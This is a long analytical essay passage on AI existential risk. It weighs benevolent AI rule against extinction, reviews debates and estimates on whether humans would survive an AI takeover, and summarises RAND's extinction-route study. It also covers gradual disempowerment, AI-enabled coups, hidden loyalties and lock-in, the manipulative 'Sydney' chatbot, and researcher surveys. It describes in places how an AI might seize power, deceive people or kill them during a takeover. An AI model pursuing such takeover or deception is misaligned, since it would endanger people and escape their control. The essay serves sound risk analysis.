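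Having little influence over how the world goes is different from belonging to a species that has none. A sceptic can answer that few people have ever had much influence. Most people who lived before the twentieth century could not vote, and one vote among millions rarely decides anything now. Sutton made a similar point about who controls states and nuclear weapons. But subjects of an absolute monarch could hope that later generations would limit the crown's power, and in several countries they did. Permanent AI rule would remove that possibility for everyone.

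That makes the loss serious, but we still need to compare it with extinction. One way is to ask what risk of extinction a person would accept to avoid being ruled by a perfectly benevolent AI. Let a self-governing future be worth *V* and extinction 0, and suppose the person would accept a risk of at most *q*. At that limit, the gamble and the benevolent ruler are equally good, so the future under the ruler is worth (1 − *q*)*V*. Losing self-government therefore loses *qV*, while extinction loses *V*, so losing self-government is *q* times as bad as extinction.

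Someone who would accept a 5 per cent risk that everyone dies therefore thinks that permanent benevolent rule is 5 per cent as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks it is nearly as bad would have to accept a risk of 90 per cent or more. People have sometimes taken very large risks for political freedom, but they usually risked their own lives in the hope that others would live on in freedom. A gamble on extinction would risk the others' lives too, and if it failed, nobody would be left to be free. Probably few people would accept a high value of *q* after thinking about this.

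A defender of self-government can reject the comparison's assumption that losing it would leave other goods intact. Perhaps much of the value of human achievements depends on people directing their own history. A cure that scientists find after generations of work would then be worth more than the same cure from a guardian who already knew it. If this were true of nearly everything worthwhile, losing self-government would destroy almost all of the future's value even if everyone were happy.

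To hold that benevolent AI rule is as bad as extinction, one has to think that self-government accounts for nearly all of what is good about the human future. This would imply that most human lives so far have been worth very little, since most people have lived under rulers nobody chose. Yet friendship, raising children and enjoying music do not seem to lose their value under such rulers. A more moderate view would be that self-government accounts for a substantial part of what is good about the human future, but not nearly all of it. Permanent benevolent rule would then be a great loss, and it might count as an existential catastrophe if the threshold for one is low, but people would have good reason to choose it over extinction.

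## Whether humans would survive an AI takeover

People could live under AI rule, whether kind or cruel, only if the AI let them survive. Writers who agree that AI systems might seize power against human wishes disagree about whether it would. Some expect the systems to kill everyone, while others think many people would probably survive because sparing humanity would take so few of the systems' resources.

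Public warnings about AI seldom discuss whether humans would survive a takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had publicly acknowledged some chance of AI killing off humanity within ten years. According to Axios, experts worry both about people using powerful AI as a weapon and about people losing control of it. The dispute over survival concerns loss of control, and most of the probabilities in it assume a successful takeover.

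### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the bleakest answer in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A critical review, *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that they think everyone will almost certainly die if anyone builds superintelligent AI, and that they find this about as obvious as that a human would lose to the chess program Stockfish. Soares gave the basic reasoning earlier in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an AI completely indifferent to humans does not hate you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

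Living things store energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The sun holds vastly more, but an indifferent AI would use both, as long as it got more energy out of the biosphere than it spent collecting it. The extra energy could let it launch spacecraft slightly sooner, and because the universe is expanding, spacecraft that leave sooner can reach more galaxies.

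People could also die as a side effect of the AI's other projects. If the AI enclosed the sun in solar collectors, Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, who answered Soares in the comments, thinks it more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate.

Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman replied that even several superintelligent guards for each human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans. Shulman's reply works for an AI whose power is secure, but an AI that is still fighting for control might have no guards to spare.

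In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt accepts much of this. He thinks that if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he disagrees with Soares that they would have no such motive.

### The cost of keeping humans alive

An AI that spared humanity would have to expand a little more slowly at first to keep Earth habitable. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth. Greenblatt also estimates that sparing humanity would reduce the AI's resources by well under a billionth. Preserving Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled, but probably still less than a billionth.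 Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their minds, might take about a trillionth.

Yudkowsky uses a similar number in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to argue that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight. He calculates that leaving a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would reduce the energy an AI collects by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or just under half a billionth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse even though he could easily afford it.

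Christiano draws the opposite lesson from human spending. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a version of Yudkowsky's essay, complained that it did not engage with this argument.

The two comparisons are compatible. Arnault has no particular reason to give money to one stranger, and the smallness of the sum doesn't give him one. But he would readily spend $77 on something he liked even slightly. Similarly, sparing humans would take so little of an AI's resources that even a weak motive would be enough, but this doesn't show that an AI would have one. According to the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would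 need to care about humans only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them.

### Where a motive might come from

Christiano expects an AI's preferences to form through a messy process, so there are many ways it could end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. He thinks the probability of this could be as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent. Another commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. It might then leave humans alone without being fond of them, just as it would have left intelligent octopuses alone.

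Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *resembling* humans, but such an AI might build an improved imitation of humanity, which Soares counts as killing us. People who wanted to preserve nature might similarly redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

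A vague fondness for humans may not protect the people who already exist, because an AI that liked happy people could satisfy that preference by making new ones. Sparing existing people requires a more specific preference. Christiano also concedes that an AI could have a tiny preference against sparing people, or might not like humans very much. If sparing people takes almost no resources, their survival depends on small details of the AI's values, which nobody can yet predict.

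An AI might also keep humans alive to trade with them, though human labour would probably not be enough to ensure their survival. The principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle does not guarantee a wage people can live on. For comparison, there are far fewer horses now than before the car, and people keep them largely for entertainment. Soares adds that an AI would stop trading with humans once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners.

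An AI that expected to meet aliens could instead keep people alive, or store their brains, in case the aliens would pay for them. Soares finds the sale of stored brains plausible, but says people who ask why an AI would kill us are not usually thinking of an alien zoo.

An AI might also be cautious because it could not be sure that it had won. Christiano suggests that other powers could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated its makers, and then reward it for behaving kindly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sparing humanity would take a billionth of the AI's resources, that the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that someone is testing it, and that the reward would be worth a hundredth of its resources. The expected reward is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ of its resources, ten times what sparing humanity would take.

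This argument works only if the AI accepts such reasoning and doesn't think other testers are equally likely to reward cruelty. Christiano and Greenblatt also appeal to evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent has reason to help distant agents it will never meet, because its choice is evidence of what similar agents will choose. Soares said that this had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. Outside powers might also make things worse. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might harm humans to threaten someone who cares about them, which could be worse for the victims than death.

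### When slight concern would not be enough

Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is conflict among the AI systems. A few days' head start makes almost no difference to what AI systems obtain in total, but it could give one of them a much larger share. An AI that slowed down to protect people might lose a close race, so even AI systems that mildly preferred human survival could make Earth uninhabitable.

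Weak AI systems may be more dangerous to people during a takeover than strong ones. An overwhelmingly powerful system could take control without much killing. A weaker one might have to carry out threats to make people back down, or start a pandemic because it had no other way to stop them resisting. Greenblatt adds that earlier failed attempts by other AI systems could also kill many people. But an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to limit deaths.

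Greenblatt describes two further reasons why an AI that cared slightly about humans might not save them. It might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it, though such an AI would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal. Or it might never get round to saving anyone. Human organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when they require few resources, and an AI might be too.

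### The estimates and what drives them

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of causing billions of deaths, though not necessarily extinction. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of literal extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

| Cause of death | Deaths, given a takeover | Chance of extinction |
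|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% |

The figures for extinction add up to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average share who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

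These numbers depend heavily on his guess that there is an 85 per cent chance AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. He allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough to stop industry from killing people. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is then 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 per cent, which he raises a little because the motive might be strong or the AI might not want rapid growth. A commenter on the notes put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent instead of 85 lowers the 68 per cent to about 12.

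No AI system has held power, so neither figure is based on observation. An earlier comment on Soares's post, apparently also by Greenblatt, put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, and a later edit lowered this to 20 per cent. The estimates are good evidence that well-informed people disagree and that near-certainty in either direction is hard to justify.

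Greenblatt's definition of extinction also affects the result. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to the death of every human within 300 years, but does not count people as dead if they agreed to become uploads. If everyone did so, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct in the biological sense, but not by his definition.

### RAND's study of how AI could cause extinction

An AI that aimed to kill everyone would still need a way to do it. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team hypothesised that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.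 They then tried to disprove this by considering how AI might cause extinction using nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate.

Nuclear war did not meet their standard. The world's more than 12,000 warheads could not directly hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland. Even explosions over the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

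The team considered pathogens a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), concludes that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

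Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND accepted this as a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, though it was unclear how AI would help cause it.

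In every scenario, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human workers. The last requirement is demanding because the power stations and data centres that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. But an AI could combine methods. According to the report, a pathogen would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

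The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The Germans went on to murder about 100,000 Dutch Jews during the occupation, which supports the point.

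The objection doesn't refute RAND's calculations, because RAND deliberately asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it could take over. But it does limit what those calculations imply about survival after a takeover. An AI that permanently ruled the world would already control the physical systems, would have much less need to deceive anyone, and could take its time learning to manage without human workers. Of RAND's four requirements, only the goal of extinction would remain in serious doubt. Even that goal would be unnecessary if industrial growth made Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but the team did not examine this one.

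### Survival and the long-run future

Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt expect that an AI takeover would probably make the future worse even if people survived. Soares says that whether humans end up dead or in an alien zoo "doesn't much matter" compared with what happens to the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could reach. But Shulman thinks most people care much more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

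Suppose an AI takes over without killing anyone and leaves humans a comfortable Earth, but uses everything else for purposes of no value. This is far better than extinction for the people alive at the time, who lose power over their future but keep their lives, their families and most of what they do every day. But it is almost as bad as extinction to someone who weighs only the long-run future and thinks its value is proportional to the resources put to good use. If Earth is a billionth of what humanity could have had, all but a billionth of that value is lost.

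One takeover can also be worse than another by one of the two concerns and better by the other. The table adds a takeover in which the AI kills everyone but builds a civilisation a quarter as valuable as the one humans would have built, roughly in line with Christiano's guess for an unaligned AI.

| Takeover | People alive now | Share of long-run value kept |
|---|---|---|
| AI spares everyone on Earth and wastes the rest | All live | One billionth |
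| AI kills everyone and wastes everything | All die | None |
| AI kills everyone and builds a good civilisation | All die | One quarter |

Someone concerned only with people alive now prefers the first takeover and has no preference between the other two. Someone concerned only with the long-run future strongly prefers the takeover that kills everyone but builds a good civilisation, and sees almost no difference between the other two. Most people have both concerns and would have to decide how much weight to give each.

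The difference also affects which precautions seem worth taking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent and that half of humanity would die in one. The expected number of deaths is 0.10 × 0.50 × 8 billion = 400 million. Halving the chance of a takeover would save 200 million lives in expectation, and so would halving the share of people who die. But if a takeover wastes everything beyond Earth, halving its chance preserves about 5 per cent of the future's value, while making the takeover less deadly preserves at most a ten-billionth. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance and fewer nuclear weapons. Even if these measures did nothing to keep AI from power, they might therefore be among the best precautions for people alive now.

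Survival on Earth is a tiny share of the long-run future only in comparison with the rest of the universe. If Earth supported eight billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived a hundred years, there would be 80 million billion lives. Someone who thinks value has an upper limit could regard those lives as most of what mattered, and whether the AI kills everyone would then be a central question about the long-run future too.

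Bare survival isn't enough for the people alive now, either. Greenblatt notes that some outcomes for them could be as bad as death or worse, and a shelter on a planet without oceans would be a poor substitute for the world they knew. An AI could also let everyone live out a normal life but prevent them from having children, in which case humans would be extinct within about a century.

Shulman thinks these differences make accuracy important in public warnings. If an AI would probably spare many people, telling an audience that everyone will almost certainly die could frighten people who care mainly about their families into supporting a campaign whose real aim is to secure the cosmic endowment. He compares this to climate activists falsely claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denies misleading anyone, because he does expect people to die. He also doubts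 that most people, on reflection, care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and those they love. But listeners may disagree with him about what they would want on reflection, and a 50 per cent chance of losing one's family is alarming enough that warnings don't need to present it as certain.

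## Existential catastrophe without an AI takeover

An existential catastrophe could happen without an AI system seizing power and without anyone dying. People could permanently lose control of the future if companies and governments gradually stopped needing them, or if a few people used obedient AI to rule everyone else. On Bostrom's definition, humanity could also cause an existential catastrophe by giving up advanced technology forever.

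### Why institutions serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states currently produce much of what people want, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The paper suggests that people may have more influence because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought, and so have to keep people alive and willing to take part. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

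In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. If AI could do nearly all mental work better than people, few harder tasks would be left for them.

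Firms that kept humans in charge would then lose business to firms that did not. Employers would also save money by replacing people with software, because minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes mostly don't apply to it. People would have less reason to train for jobs that AI was about to take, which would make AI more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be weak evidence that workers were safe.

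Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they too have depended on human hosts. This limits the harm they can do, since an ideology that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could spread ideas without that limit.

As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading, so the case shows how an AI-made pattern can reproduce but not that culture can spread without people.

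States need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced. The need for skilled workers and motivated armies gave governments a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue often listen less to their citizens, and a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might do the same. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to word them, and even what the existing law is.

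Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what the economy and the state do. This need not shorten anyone's life. They compare it to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists now produce more elaborate work and reach wider audiences than before, although their cultures are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities and die earlier as a result.

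### How losses in one system spread to the others

To repair the damage to people's economic position, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, so they would have more to lose if it ignored their interests. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI-made media would gain power over what they read and watched.

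Companies can also use economic power to change politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades through lobbying and advertising. AI companies already have reasons to oppose some regulation, and their influence would grow with their share of the economy. All of this could happen through companies and officials responding to local incentives, without any person or AI system planning to disempower humanity.

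The result might be permanent because people would have lost their usual ways of correcting it. A population that supplied no labour, taxes or soldiers could not threaten to withhold them. AI surveillance might let a state stop protests before they spread. People might also disagree about whether anything was wrong, since growth would be high, crime would be low, and AI systems would produce much of the news. A country that put humans back in charge could fall behind rivals that did not.

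Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, tax AI revenues, or restrict AI ownership of assets. But the more money such rules cost, the stronger the incentive to evade them, so Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing careers, also says it is unclear what anyone could do about the problem.

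Sienicki and Sienicki break this route into three steps and insist that each needs its own argument: authority passes to AI systems, people's ability to direct events erodes, and realistic ways of restoring it disappear. The case for the first step is strong, because firms and governments have obvious reasons to adopt AI. Oil states give some support to the second, though Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. The third has the least support. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the familiar ways of regaining influence would weaken, but people might find others.

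### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also argues that an AI catastrophe could build up slowly. She distinguishes decisive risks, which involve an abrupt, large-scale event such as a superintelligence seizing control, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irrecoverable collapse. Ord had described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, so her accumulative category covers cases that his wording leaves out.

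Her main example is set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Hackers can also exploit billions of poorly protected household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot organise a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

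Kasirzadeh's scenario differs from gradual disempowerment in how it ends. Institutions become fragile and then break, and many people would presumably die. In gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, institutions may work more efficiently than ever but no longer serve people. A tougher power grid would make Kasirzadeh's collapse less likely, but it wouldn't keep institutions working for people.

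Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That explains how a collapse could reach every country but not why the survivors could never rebuild, so her argument is more convincing about global catastrophe than existential catastrophe. It still gives researchers a good reason to stop treating misinformation, surveillance and job losses as unrelated to existential risk, since any of them could make a later shock harder to survive.

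### Whether people would notice and respond

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise against changes they dislike, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly expect it to fail. Fear of AI could likewise cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technology has replaced many workers. The upheaval might slow the adoption of AI, reverse it, or send different countries in different directions.

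Humanity seems unlikely to become powerless gradually without serious conflict, but resistance might come too late to restore human influence. Strikes do the most damage while employers still need workers, and soldiers can refuse orders only while armies still employ them. If automation were fast, a protest movement might become large only after its members had lost most of their bargaining power.

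A different objection, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that anyone who had solved alignment could have truthful, superintelligent assistants that would warn them if their choices were leading to disaster. The post argues that the people in charge would also have selfish reasons to keep control. For example, a shareholder who learned that a reorganisation would put her company beyond her control would probably vote against it. The post also criticises Kulveit and colleagues for never explaining concretely how a small ruling group would lose control.

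Good advice from AI helps only people who can act on it. An AI adviser might correctly tell a hundred companies that they would all be better off if humans stayed in charge, but each company could still gain by being the first to remove humans from control. The advisers could help negotiate an agreement, but somebody would have to enforce it. An ordinary citizen with one cheap AI assistant might also have to argue with a government that had thousands of better ones.

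The strength of the competitive pressure depends on how much human control slows a company's growth. Suppose two groups of companies start out equal in size, and the group without human control grows by 10 per cent a year while the group with humans in charge grows by 9 per cent. After a century, the companies with humans in charge still hold 29 per cent of the combined wealth. If human control reduced their growth to 5 per cent, they would hold less than 1 per cent. Reliable AI could reduce the slowdown, because owners could set its goals, check its results and leave the details to it. The objection is therefore strong if alignment is dependable and barely slows growth, and much weaker if every check on AI slows a company down.

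Ownership might not protect people even then. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. But the power passed to other people, and many aristocrats stayed rich, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for everyone losing out to machines. *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* also expresses doubt that such changes would cause huge numbers of deaths, for instance through starvation.

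*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expresses doubt that humans as a whole would lose control, but accepts that power might become extremely concentrated. If the people at the top can use AI to keep their own power, continued human control is little comfort to anyone else.

### How a few people could seize power

Anyone who wants to rule a country has so far needed the cooperation of many others. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to arrest opponents, guard prisons and collect taxes, and those people may refuse.

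Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let people seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, by doing their work. A head of state might openly demand that military and government systems obey him personally. A developer might sell armies and ministries systems secretly trained to be loyal to the developer. Or the leaders of an AI company might keep the most capable systems to themselves, giving them the equivalent of a huge staff of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers before anyone else had one.

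Governments could remove the human check on power without intending to help a dictator. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials under a government's control don't take bribes, build rival centres of power or challenge orders out of personal conviction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that faster and perhaps cheaper AI systems should replace human operators. It asks whether people could still disobey orders when AI systems control dangerous weapons. A leader might discover only afterwards that hardly anyone is left to refuse an illegal order.

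AI soldiers need not be more obedient to a usurper than human ones, because developers could train them to refuse illegal orders. They might keep refusing when a frightened conscript would give in. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend checks for hidden loyalties and rules against AI assistance with coups. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusals from every copy at once, whereas a general has to win over human soldiers, who can talk to each other and change sides.

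A coup in one country would not normally be an existential catastrophe, because other countries could outlast or defeat the regime. The new rulers would have to dominate the world, or similar groups would have to take over all the major powers. A large lead in AI might make this possible, but the argument about soldiers and officials doesn't establish it.

### How long their rule could last

Most regimes end because rulers die, heirs want something different, officials disobey, subjects rebel or foreign armies invade. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, could deal with most of these threats. AI systems do not age. They could store identical copies of a regime's goals in many places and repair any copy that changed, so that each generation of enforcers had the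 same goals as the last. A global regime would have no foreign enemies. Institutions built this way could last for millions of years.

For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its average chance of falling in any one year has to be below about one in 1.4 million. Suppose AI removed every cause of collapse except one, such as a quarrel among the rulers or an unnoticed flaw in the enforcers. If that cause had a yearly chance of one in 10,000, the regime would have an even chance of falling within about 7,000 years. Seven thousand years of tyranny would be horrific, and it could still ruin the long-run future if the regime's fall also brought down civilisation.

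The value of a permanent dictatorship would also depend on the dictator. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the resulting society could be anything from as good as possible to as bad as possible. It considers the hopeful argument that someone who owned a galaxy could satisfy all his selfish wants with a tiny part of it, so even a weak desire to do good might determine how he used the rest. But he might prefer to build endless temples to his god, or he could refuse to learn what was morally right in case it changed his mind. Greaves stipulates that her dictatorships are bleak, but a real one would count as an existential catastrophe only if its rulers were likely to waste or ruin most of the future.

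Such a regime falls outside the Safety Report's definition of loss of control, although almost everyone could be as powerless as they would be under a ruling AI. "Loss of human control" therefore doesn't fully describe what people fear. Solving alignment wouldn't remove this danger, because a usurper needs AI systems that reliably do what he wants.

### Permanent bans and temporary pauses

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches technological maturity, as an existential catastrophe, and it can happen without anyone seizing power. He thought a mature civilisation could settle space, improve human biology and create new kinds of minds, so humanity would miss nearly all of this if it never matured. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might therefore be an existential catastrophe, even if people adopted it peacefully and lived well under it.

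Whether a permanent ban on advanced AI would be an existential catastrophe depends on what else the ban prevented. Human scientists might reach technological maturity without advanced AI, even if it took them thousands of years longer. It also depends on how dangerous AI is. If developing AI would give the future an expected value of 20 and a permanent ban would give it 30, the ban would improve humanity's prospects. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has little reason to call a permanent ban a catastrophe, at least when measuring the loss by expected value.

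Well-known proposals to stop AI development have been temporary or conditional. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In 2025, a statement organised by the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. That ban could last forever if nobody met its conditions, but later generations would be free to lift it.

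Pausing AI development would lose very little of the long-run future. If a good future would last a billion years, a 20-year delay takes away one fifty-millionth of it. Reducing the chance of existential catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would preserve 50,000 times as much. The case for a pause is weaker for people alive now, since some might die waiting for medicines that AI would have helped discover.

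*Beyond Existential Risk* lists delaying AGI as one way to give humanity more time to deliberate before making irreversible decisions. But a pause could become permanent through habit, or because the body that enforced it wanted to keep its powers. The paper suggests that major international treaties, such as those on the rights of digital beings and on resources in space, should lapse unless governments renew them. A pause on AI could be set to expire in the same way.

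### Whether a contented society can be a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp objected to putting a sustainable, equal society in the same category as a war that kills everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a society that illustrates their objection, though for a different purpose. A hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. They bargain instead of going to war, and Earth is a natural paradise. By the paper's common-sense standard, people should not give up this society for a 0.1 per cent chance of a better future and a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction, however good that future would be.

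Technology keeps advancing in that society. But if it stopped before reaching technological maturity, and everything else stayed as good, most people would probably still refuse the gamble. Nobody in such a society would have been harmed, and most people there might be puzzled to hear they had suffered an existential catastrophe.

Ord's comparison with parents who refuse to educate their child suggests a reply, since the child may not know what she is missing. But whether the comparison fits depends on who made the choice. If each generation understood what advanced technology could offer and freely decided against it, the society would be more like an adult who chooses a quiet life. If the first generation built AI enforcers so that no later one could change the policy, its descendants would be like the child. The objection in that case is to the lock-in, and it would also apply if the lock-in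 forced everyone to settle space.

Bostrom's defenders can answer that contentment proves little, because people who had never heard of modern medicine could be content even though many of their children died. A society that could never leave Earth would also end when the brightening sun made the planet uninhabitable. On the total view, the lives it failed to create beyond Earth would vastly outnumber the lives it contained. These are reasons to think the society missed something, perhaps nearly everything it could have had. But if it sustained a hundred billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, it would still contain about a billion billion happy lives. Even someone who regrets the missing lives has strong reason to prefer that future to extinction, and using the same term for both makes this difference easy to forget.

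## What the published probabilities of AI catastrophe count

In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent. That month Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger's figure covered only human extinction within the next ten years. The researchers' figure also covered permanent disempowerment and had no deadline, so someone who shared Hubinger's view would probably have given AI Impacts a much higher number. The newspaper's summary changed his deadline to "this decade", which leaves only about four years.

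### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), and Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The general question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

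Two researchers could both have answered 10 per cent, one because they thought AI might kill everyone and the other because they thought it might rule a living population forever. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that such outcomes should be given separate probabilities. It is also unclear whether permanent rule by a human dictator would count, because the dictator belongs to the species that is supposed to have lost power. The question does not distinguish extinction that leaves good successors from extinction that leaves none.

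The successor survey, which AI Impacts announced in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, kept the general question. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the survey came out in September 2026, so their answers predate the AI incidents of 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median answer as 10 per cent and the mean as 18.3 per cent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more.

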